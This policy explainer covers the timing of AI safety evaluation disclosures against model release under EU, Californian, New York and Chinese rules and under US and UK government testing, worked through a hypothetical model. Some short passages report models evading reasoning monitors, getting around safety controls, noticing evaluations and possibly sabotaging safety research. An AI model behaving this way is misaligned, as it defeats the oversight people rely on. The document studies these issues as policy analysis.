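# When AI Safety Evaluations Are Disclosed: Before or After a Model Is Approved and Released

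## When a model is tested, approved and released, and who sees the results

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. These tests, called safety evaluations, measure what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, and people use the results to judge risk. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run dozens of them on a major general-purpose model, which can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. They publish much of what they find in a system card (some companies call it a model card), a public report on the model's testing and safeguards.

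Safety evaluation results can change a release decision only if the decision-makers see them beforehand. Later results can still help, because the company can tighten a safeguard or cut off access. But by then customers depend on the model, and if the company has let people download it, nobody can recall the copies.

Few governments formally approve general-purpose AI models. The company usually makes that decision itself, and the authorities and the public see the evidence on dates set by the company or by law.

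### From training to general release

Suppose a company trains a model, which we will call Heron. Over months of training, the company saves copies, called snapshots, which it can test before the final version exists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes this practice. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots, then judges the risk based on the version it intends to release and the trend leading up to it. For some biology tests, it used an early snapshot without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do.

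Heron's first users are the company's own engineers, who start writing code with it on 2 March. Internal use already carries risk because the model is working on the company's own computers. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to pass tests of alignment (whether it keeps to what its operators want) and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

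Heron's main tests follow in March, and outside testers get access on 6 April. These may be a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), or an independent evaluator, such as METR. Both tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Outside testers do not always get the version that customers get. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi noted that METR had tested an early version, which was stronger at AI research than the released one.

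On 20 April the company decides to release Heron. Companies make this decision in different ways. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

A week later, on 27 April, the company gives forty security firms access to Heron. This is the model's release, the first time people outside the developer and its testers can use it. General release, when anyone can use it, comes on 11 May. If the company decides between those dates whether to go ahead with general release, it is practising staged release. Astra also came out in steps. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations had it first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days.

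In June the company retrains Heron slightly and builds it into a new product, so the March evaluations no longer fully describe it.

Real launches are less orderly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after agents in a hacking evaluation compromised another company's systems. Astra was not involved in that incident, but OpenAI then concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws without step-by-step guidance. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

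### What a safety evaluation and a system card contain

An evaluation needs tasks, a rule for scoring them and something to compare the score with. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether the model can help with biological laboratory work. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves and, for each one, wrote three questions about an experiment that had gone wrong. Twelve experts with doctorates took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its threshold. GPT-5.5 Instant scored below it. That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI's capability results are a lower bound. The card warns that better prompts, extra training or longer attempts might bring out more ability than the testers saw.

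The GPT-6 Astra card is a good example of a full system card. It opens with a log of changes and a seven-point summary, which is also published separately as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It then briefly describes the training data and internal use before reporting results on harmful requests, users under 18, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards), malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, health advice and alignment. Most of the results compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks by hidden instruction, up from 96.23%. Other results were worse than before. Astra has more control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, and it sometimes evaded those monitors when testers pushed it to.

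The developer writes the card and chooses what goes into it. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in one hacking benchmark on GPT-5.5 Instant because of technical problems. It skipped the tests of AI self-improvement, saying that the model was weaker than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI disclosed both gaps, but a reader is unlikely to notice a gap that the developer does not mention.

Readers may also need another document alongside the card. Anthropic gives its overall view of risk in separate risk reports, which cover all its models and follow their own schedule. When it published the Fable 5.1 card on 1 September, the latest risk report described risk as of 15 July.

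### Who makes the release decision

Approval is permission from a public authority that a company must legally have before it releases a model. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a system for AI, based on how aircraft are approved. An aircraft manufacturer and the US Federal Aviation Administration design and carry out tests on prototypes together, and the manufacturer may sell the plane only after the agency has verified that it meets the rules.

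Notification means a company must tell an authority something but need not wait for its consent. The paperwork may look the same as for approval, but the two differ when evidence is missing. If Heron needed approval, an unfinished test could delay the launch, so the company would have a strong reason to finish it. With only a duty to notify, the company could launch before the test was finished.

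Informal clearance lies between the two. The company sends Heron to a government testing body and holds the launch until officials say they have no objection, although no law requires it to wait. It may do so because it wants government contracts or fears stricter rules later. The officials have influence, but neither side has a statutory deadline or a right of appeal.

Where none of these applies, the company alone decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to holding back a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI itself judges whether a model meets them. Publishing the evidence does not change who decides. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, argues that disclosing safeguards in system cards works only if release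 depends on having them.

Heron's maker decides for itself, and must notify a regulator.

### Five dates and the disclosure lag

Take one of Heron's evaluations, a test of whether its safeguards block dangerous questions about biology. Five dates matter, along with the release itself.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The company runs the test | 16 March |
| The company understands the result | 30 March |
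| The company decides to release Heron | 20 April |
| The regulator sees the result | 22 April |
| *Release (forty security firms get access)* | *27 April* |
| The public sees the result | 11 May |

A test can finish before anyone understands its result, because a raw score can mislead when seen alone. On one hard set of biology prompts, GPT-5.5 Instant's own training prevented harmful answers in only 48.1% of cases, well below the scores of related models. OpenAI then tested the model together with the automated monitors that surround it, which is closer to what users would encounter, and the figure rose to 92.3%.

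The disclosure lag is the time from a model's release to the disclosure of its evaluation:

disclosure lag = date of disclosure − date of release

Heron's lag is −5 days for the regulator (22 April minus 27 April) and +14 days for the public (11 May minus 27 April).

Both figures can mislead. The regulator received the result before launch, so its lag is negative, but the company had made its decision two days earlier. Five days' warning is useful mainly to a regulator with the power to stop a launch. The company can truthfully say that it published the system card on the day of general release, but measuring the public's lag from that day gives zero and leaves out the two weeks in which forty firms were already using Heron.

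The lag can also differ from one result to another. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September, the day of release, but corrected the scores on a set of health questions on 22 September after finding a faulty configuration. The corrected scores therefore had a lag of 19 days, compared with zero for the originals.

In a wider count, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that of 1,493 social impact evaluations developers reported on their own models, 87% came out at release and 13% afterwards. The later reports tended to be fuller, but a model might already be in wide use by then, so they could come too late for people choosing between models. The count leaves out results that developers never published.

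### Why evidence comes late

Late evidence is evidence relevant to a release decision that reaches the decision-maker after the decision has been made. It has three causes, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

Sometimes a test isn't finished in time. Suppose Heron's outside testers need eight weeks for a hacking exercise and get two. On 20 April no one inside or outside the company knows what the full exercise would show, so a law requiring the company to share its results would yield nothing. Finishing the exercise would take earlier access to snapshots, more testers, or a later launch. Developers do release models on provisional findings. OpenAI described its jailbreak results for GPT-5.5 Instant, which were worse than the previous model's, as "directional rather than definitive".

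In other cases, someone knows the result but does not pass it on. If Heron had needed approval and the regulator had granted it on 10 April, more testing time would not have helped, because the company had understood its biology result eleven days earlier. The same failure can happen inside a company when a testing team's finding never reaches the managers who decide. The remedy in these cases is a duty to hand over results by a fixed date, with penalties for breaking it and protection for employees who speak up.

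Some problems show up only in wide use. If a fault occurs at random once in every 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 trials will miss it about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905), while a million uses a day will produce about 100 cases daily. Anthropic found a fault this rare when monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, which got around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. Models may also behave differently when tested. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being evaluated, and Anthropic says this makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

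Some risks become evident only after a model is released. A disclosure deadline cannot reveal them sooner, and longer testing may still miss them. It helps to widen access gradually, monitor how the model is used, and keep the ability to restrict it. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it thinks monitoring after launch may catch influence campaigns better than testing beforehand.

The dates in the table help to distinguish the causes. If the company understood the result of a planned test only after 20 April, the test ran late. If it understood the result in March but the decision-maker didn't see it until May, someone held it back. If the first sign of a fault came from customers, wide use probably revealed it. This is open to dispute, because a company has an obvious motive to say that only wide use could have exposed a fault that a longer test would have found.

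### What a regulator needs and what the public needs

A regulator that can stop or restrict Heron needs the evidence before release, in enough detail to check the company's reasoning, which means the test questions, the failed attempts and the exact version of the model. Members of the public cannot stop the launch, but they need the main findings for their own decisions, such as which chatbot a hospital should choose or which new attacks a security team should expect. They need those findings by the day that they, or people who wish them harm, can first use the model. Often they must rely on a single source. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results, on safety and other topics, and found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

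The details a regulator needs can also help attackers. If Heron's card included the prompts that beat its safeguards, anyone could copy them. Even a bare list of safeguards carries some risk. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* warns that such a list lets offenders find the models without those safeguards.

In software security, whoever finds a flaw customarily tells the maker first and the public later, once the maker has had time to repair it. OpenAI followed this custom when Astra discovered two previously unknown software flaws during a test. The company told the public that the flaws existed while it was still reporting the details to the maintainers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of downloadable models, cites earlier work on how long such a delay should last and whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.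 Much depends on whether attackers would learn of the flaw anyway and whether defenders can put a fix in place. Fixes are harder to make for AI because a weakness that comes from a model's training may have no quick repair, whereas a vendor can usually patch a program. Waiting for a repair could therefore delay disclosure indefinitely.

Some knowledge stays secret even longer. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study the risk of nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so a government may know more about that risk than the company whose model it is testing.

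Developers already write separately for regulators and the public. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice give a confidential Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, and OpenAI prepares one alongside its public system cards. Heron's maker could give the regulator the full set of successful attacks in early April, publish the score and explain what it means on 27 April, and publish the attacks once they no longer work. A company may be tempted to withhold an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous, but a regulator with the full version can check what the company cut.

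## What the law requires before, at and after release

No law in the European Union, California or New York requires Heron's maker to get permission before releasing its model. The company must send some documents to the authorities and post others on its website, but it can then launch without waiting for a reply. China comes closest to requiring approval, because a company there must complete a security assessment and a government filing before it opens a chatbot to the public.

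A developer selling into the EU must give its first notice at about the time training starts, but the regulator may not receive the full safety results until three weeks after customers get the model.

### The EU: a notice while the model is still in training

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These models match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, so the harm they cause could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

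The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from the day the model crosses the threshold or the day the developer learns that it will. Developers plan training runs well ahead, so they usually learn early. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), they should estimate total training compute before the main run begins and notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold. If Heron's developer had made its estimate on 1 October, the notice would have been due by 15 October, more than six months before the April release.

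The notice contains little beyond the amount of computation, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer arrived at it. It includes no safety results because there is no finished model to test. Officials learn that a large model is coming, so they can start preparing questions.

A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It should then supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details of the model's design and training. The Commission therefore gets more early evidence from developers who dispute the systemic-risk label than from those who accept it. Making the argument does not suspend the developer's duties. A developer also cannot win the argument by pointing to safeguards, because the Commission takes the view that a well-guarded model still poses the risk.

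The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 sets no deadline for adding a model, so the public cannot rely on the list for advance notice of a release.

### The Model Report and the fifteen-day allowance

The AI Office receives safety results later, on exact dates set by the Code of Practice rather than the Act. The Act requires developers to test their models and keep records of the results, which the AI Office can ask to see. The Code is voluntary. Developers that sign it accept its detailed commitments as their way of meeting the Act's requirements, and those that don't must comply by other means.

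The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk. A signatory must first settle its framework, a written policy on how it will assess and limit risk, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It also completes a full risk assessment before the launch, and gives the AI Office the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market.

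The report must include every evaluation result that helps in understanding the systemic risks, and explain how the company ran and scored the tests. It must also include at least five examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, chosen at random, which prevents the company from picking flattering ones. The company may redact only what national security law requires.

"By the time" allows Heron's maker to send the report in the morning and launch that afternoon. The experts who led drafting of this chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, but even a unit that size could not check a long technical report in a few hours.

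The Code also lets a signatory deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that judgement. It must also describe anything about the model that changes the wider picture of risk, such as a new training technique. It does not have to include the full evaluation results, the sample outputs or the reports of outside evaluators.

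Fifteen business days is three weeks if there are no public holidays. Heron went to forty security firms on 27 April, so its full Model Report could arrive on 18 May, a week after general release. One argument for allowing this is that the company must have finished its risk assessment before launch, so only the write-up is late, and few people would want to hold back a safe model over paperwork. But for those three weeks, officials have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence, which the company already has.

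The date also depends on what counts as placing a model on the market. The Act's definition covers the first supply of a model in the EU for use in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. If one of Heron's forty early users is a German firm, the Model Report is probably due on 27 April, but if all forty are American, it may not be due until 11 May. The Commission says it judges such cases individually.

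### Updates, incidents and what the public sees

Signatories must revise a Model Report when they have reason to think their case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools or someone has found a better way to test it. For their most capable models, they must send an updated report at least every six months. They can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed, if they will launch a more capable one within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed.

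When a company deliberately changes a model, as Heron's maker does in June, and the change undermines the old assessment, the company must finish the updated report before customers get the new version. It then has five business days to share the update with the AI Office, and the 15-day allowance applies here too, so the AI Office may not see the update until after the release.

Serious incidents have tighter deadlines. The clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and the time allowed depends on the harm:

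- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company's systems;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights.

The company must send these first reports even if it only suspects, on reasonable grounds, that its model caused the harm. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

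The public gets much less information. Signatories commit to publishing summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "as necessary", which leaves them a good deal of discretion. The Act separately requires a public summary of the content used to train a model, but that mainly interests copyright holders. A European hospital choosing a chatbot on launch day will usually have to rely on the developer's own system card.

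### The AI Office's powers and its first requests

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise breaches until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now demand documents, obtain access to models for its own tests, order corrective measures and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

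The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) details how officials get access to a model. They can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, including the weights and the source code. They can also make the company switch off its logs so that it cannot watch what they test. In urgent cases, the Commission may order a company to keep a model off the market if the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act. A developer that hears nothing from the Commission can release its model.

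The AI Office first used its new powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while the legal site Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) was already reporting the requests on 26 August, and Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that she discussed the requests there over the weekend of 29 and 30 August, before the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies.

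The Commission sent two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and how developers monitor models once they are on the market. The other, about copyright, went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*, Virkkunen said that about ten developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions and about 20 companies received the copyright questions. Mondaq says that more than 30 companies received the copyright set, but that figure seems to be the total for both. Virkkunen also said that the Commission had enclosed guidance on carrying out outside evaluations, and that good evaluations take enough time as well as expertise. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies,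 according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

Developers of general-purpose models must answer the AI Office's letters, even though the letters are headed "Simple request for information". The European Commission's *Article 91* says that the developer "shall supply the information requested" by a date that the Commission sets in the letter. For some other AI products, the Act makes replies to a simple request voluntary.

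The AI Office's requests are therefore useful for getting evidence from companies that have not signed the Code, since those companies don't have to submit a Model Report at launch. But the office has to know what to ask for and when. If it first writes to a company months after a release, the evidence will arrive late even if the company replies promptly.

### California: a public report by the day of release

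California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys such a model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card counts as the report if it covers the required points.

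SB 53 gives the public more than the EU's rule does, because developers must publish the report to everyone, at or before release, instead of sending it to a single office. But it covers a narrower set of risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could comply without mentioning how its model treats children or how often it gives bad medical advice.

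Whether Heron's maker publishes its evaluation results on time under SB 53 depends on why it gives outside firms early access. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Heron's maker gives forty security firms access on 27 April and publishes its evaluation results on 11 May. If the firms are using Heron to find flaws in their own software, the company has deployed it and the results are two weeks late. If they are mainly testing Heron, the results are on time. Many early-access programmes do some of both, and companies have a reason to describe them as testing because it lets them publish later.

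SB 53 also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the EU's. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Ordinary reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and urgent ones go to whichever authority can act, such as the police. California's deadline for urgent cases is shorter than the EU's, but the EU has a five-day limit for a serious cyberattack that puts nobody in physical danger. California's definition of a critical incident is also quite narrow. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury.

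Developers above the revenue threshold must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, unless the company proposes another reasonable schedule. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The law does not let the state delay a release while officials read a report.

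### New York from January 2027, and the question of federal law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite much of it, and the 2026 amendments brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and, by the time they deploy a new model, a transparency report. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Charnock and colleagues note that developers must also send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

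The original bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed this ban, which would have mattered more than any deadline. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, but a court could have enforced the ban. The final law focuses on what developers must write down and disclose.

No federal measure appears to have displaced either law as of early December 2026. President Trump has issued an executive order opposing state regulation of AI, but overriding a state statute would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. A company planning a launch in 2027 will therefore probably have to meet both states' deadlines. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a comparable federal incident-reporting scheme in place of its own.

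### China: filing before a public launch

China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and six other agencies brought into force in August 2023. The measures require a security assessment and a filing for any public service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators apply this requirement to general-purpose chatbots.

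In practice, the company tests its model and sends the results to the provincial branch of the internet regulator. Officials there run their own checks and pass the file to Beijing. The company opens the service to the public once the regulator has accepted the filing. Baidu, for example, began inviting people to try its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after receiving clearance.

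It is debatable whether this counts as approval. The Interim Measures use the term "filing", and the older algorithm rules they refer to give a company ten working days after its service starts to submit the form. The requirement to finish the model's filing before the service starts comes largely from how officials apply the rules. The distinction matters little to a developer that wants to operate in China, because it has to wait either way. But it has less certainty about how long the wait will be than it would under a statutory approval system with a fixed timetable.

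Chinese officials therefore see test results before the public can use a model, which no EU or US rule guarantees. But they look for rather different things. Technical requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 call for companies to put at least 1,000 questions to a model and show that at least 90% of its answers are acceptable. The risks the committee lists mostly concern content, such as material that threatens state power, discriminates against groups or infringes people's rights. A model could meet these requirements even if its developer knew little about whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

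### Months of internal use

The company uses Heron internally for eight weeks before releasing it, and the duties that depend on release do not yet apply. In some ways this is the riskiest period, because the model may be working on the code for its own safeguards while the company is still learning what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in software or corrupt the training data of its successors.

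The EU rules cover the period before release better than they first appear to, though not clearly. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, and the developer must assess systemic risk throughout. However, IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act also exempts some purely internal uses, but the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

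Under the guidelines, a company also places a model on the market when it uses the model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. If the company uses Heron to write code for an app it already sells, the Commission could argue that Heron was on the market from 2 March and that the Model Report was due that day. If researchers only use Heron to help design the next model, the company has a good argument that this is development work and that nothing is due yet. The same engineers may use Heron for both in one afternoon. Until the Commission takes a position in a real case, a cautious company would have its report ready before internal use becomes routine.

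California's quarterly summaries address this more directly because they do not depend on a release, but their timing is a weakness. If Heron's maker sends one at the end of March, when the model has been in use for four weeks, it may contain little about the model. The next is due at the end of June, two months after release. Chinese officials see even less, because the Interim Measures do not apply to a company that offers no service to the public.

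None of these laws specifies in detail what a company should reveal about internal use. Charnock and colleagues try to provide that detail. They consider having developers either add a section on internal use to the system card for each new model or publish a separate report at regular intervals.

The first is easier because the company is already writing the card and can limit the new section to how internal models helped build the one it is releasing. But a company publishes a card only when it releases a model, so one that uses a powerful model internally for six months, or decides never to sell it, would have nothing to publish. Work that isn't linked to a particular release, such as everyday AI research, might also go unreported.

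A separate report avoids these problems but requires a new routine. The paper proposes this option, with an update every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. The 90-day deadline is easy for a regulator to enforce, and it applies even if the company, which decides what counts as significant, reports no such change. The significant-change trigger is needed because a model can improve a great deal in three months. Much of the extra work would be light, because a report on a system whose risks had barely changed could mostly confirm the previous one.

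Not everything in such a report would be public. The paper suggests a general public version and a detailed confidential one for regulators or trusted evaluators. For companies that want to start small, it picks out four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees some?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
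- What safeguards apply to internal use?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review?

The last of these seems the most valuable because it calls for a number, and a fall in that number from one report to the next would show outsiders that people were handing over control.

Nobody outside the companies can check their answers. Charnock and colleagues accept this, but think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could be used against them later. That is optimistic, because a record exposes a false statement only if someone eventually learns the truth, and outsiders are least likely to learn the truth about internal use. Their other suggestion, giving independent evaluators access, is more convincing. It is also practical, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all given METR access to their most capable internal models for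 a joint assessment of these risks, though no law required them to.

### The rules side by side

The Code's deadlines bind only its signatories, and New York's apply from 1 January 2027.

| Law | What the developer discloses | To whom | By when | Must it wait for an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | That training will use more than 10^25 operations | Commission | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will | No |
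| EU Code of Practice | Model Report | AI Office | When the model goes on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Updated Model Report | AI Office | Normally within five business days of completing it; at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Two to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | No |
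| California SB 53 | Transparency report | Public | Before or at deployment | No |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority that can act in an emergency | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | No |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
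| New York RAISE Act | Transparency report | Public | Before or at deployment | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents | State authorities | 72 hours | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | State authorities, in confidence | Every quarter | No |
| China's Interim Measures | Security assessment and filing | Internet regulator | In practice, before the service opens to the public | Yes, in practice |

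## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments often test the strongest American models before release, although neither country has a law requiring developers to allow this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, does the testing in the United States, and UK AISI, which dates from 2023, does it in Britain. Neither body can approve or block a model, though a company may choose to wait for informal clearance.

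Under the testing agreements, most of the results stay with the tester and the developer. Officials may know weeks before launch that a model's safeguards are weak, and the public may never hear about it.

### How testers get an unreleased model

By May 2026 CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, had agreements with five developers. It signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, under an earlier name, and with three more companies on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

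The new agreements cover pre-release evaluations and security research. CAISI can also keep assessing a model once it is in use, as Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* noted. The testing takes place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), so officials can use tasks based on secret knowledge, such as how a foreign intelligence service breaks into a network.

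For Heron, the process might go like this. In late March, the company and CAISI agree on a snapshot, a start date and rules for protecting the model. On 6 April, CAISI's staff get access, perhaps to a version with its safeguards turned off. They have Heron look for flaws in software, ask it for help with dangerous biology, and then try to get past the safeguards on the normal version. If they finish in time, they tell the company what they found before its release decision on 20 April. The company can fix the problem, postpone the launch or release the model anyway. CAISI can brief other agencies, but it has no duty to tell the public anything.

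CAISI's reports on foreign models give some idea of what it measures. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning, and concludes that the model was the best Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American ones. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, few of which are public.

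CAISI has a very small budget. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for 2026, because it counts half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, and puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff.

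CAISI's findings have had little influence on the biggest decisions. Transformer reported that the centre had only a marginal role in discussions when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and when it delayed and then allowed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but senior officials and advisers whom the president listens to made the decision among themselves.

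UK AISI has no regulatory powers either. It has closer ties to the rest of its government, including the National Cyber Security Centre, and its work is more visible. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found, but none attributed to CAISI. Transformer takes this as a sign that UK AISI is better at finding them. That may be right, given the difference in staff, but CAISI could also have found weaknesses that it would not let the companies publish.

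### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump created a second way for the government to get access to unreleased models by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and defends military networks, and a consulting role to CAISI's parent agency. Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the process.

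They first had to develop classified benchmarks that test how capable a model is at cyber operations, and choose a threshold. The director of the NSA then decides, after consulting other officials, whether a given model crosses it. A model that does becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not otherwise define. A developer can ask for a decision while its model is still in development.

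If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The terms must protect the developer's secrets and guard against theft by insiders. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These are meant to be organisations that can use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure, such as a utility looking for security flaws in its own systems before attackers get the same tool.

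All of this is voluntary, and the final clause of section 3 bars using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The NSA's decision is therefore not an approval, and a company that never contacts the agency does not violate the order. But the clause covers only section 3, so agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws. In 2026, the government used such powers to make Anthropic suspend access to a model.

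The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer stayed out, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. The criteria already look somewhat too narrow. Because the benchmarks measure cyber abilities, a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping people grow dangerous viruses would fall outside the definition. CAISI might still test such a model if it had its own agreement with the developer.

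The order also gives a developer no right to see the results for its own model. Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and nobody can enforce the order in court. Suppose the NSA found that Heron could break into a common type of industrial controller but withheld the finding because its test relied on a secret technique. The company would make its decision on 20 April without knowing about the problem.

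### Ninety, thirty or fourteen days

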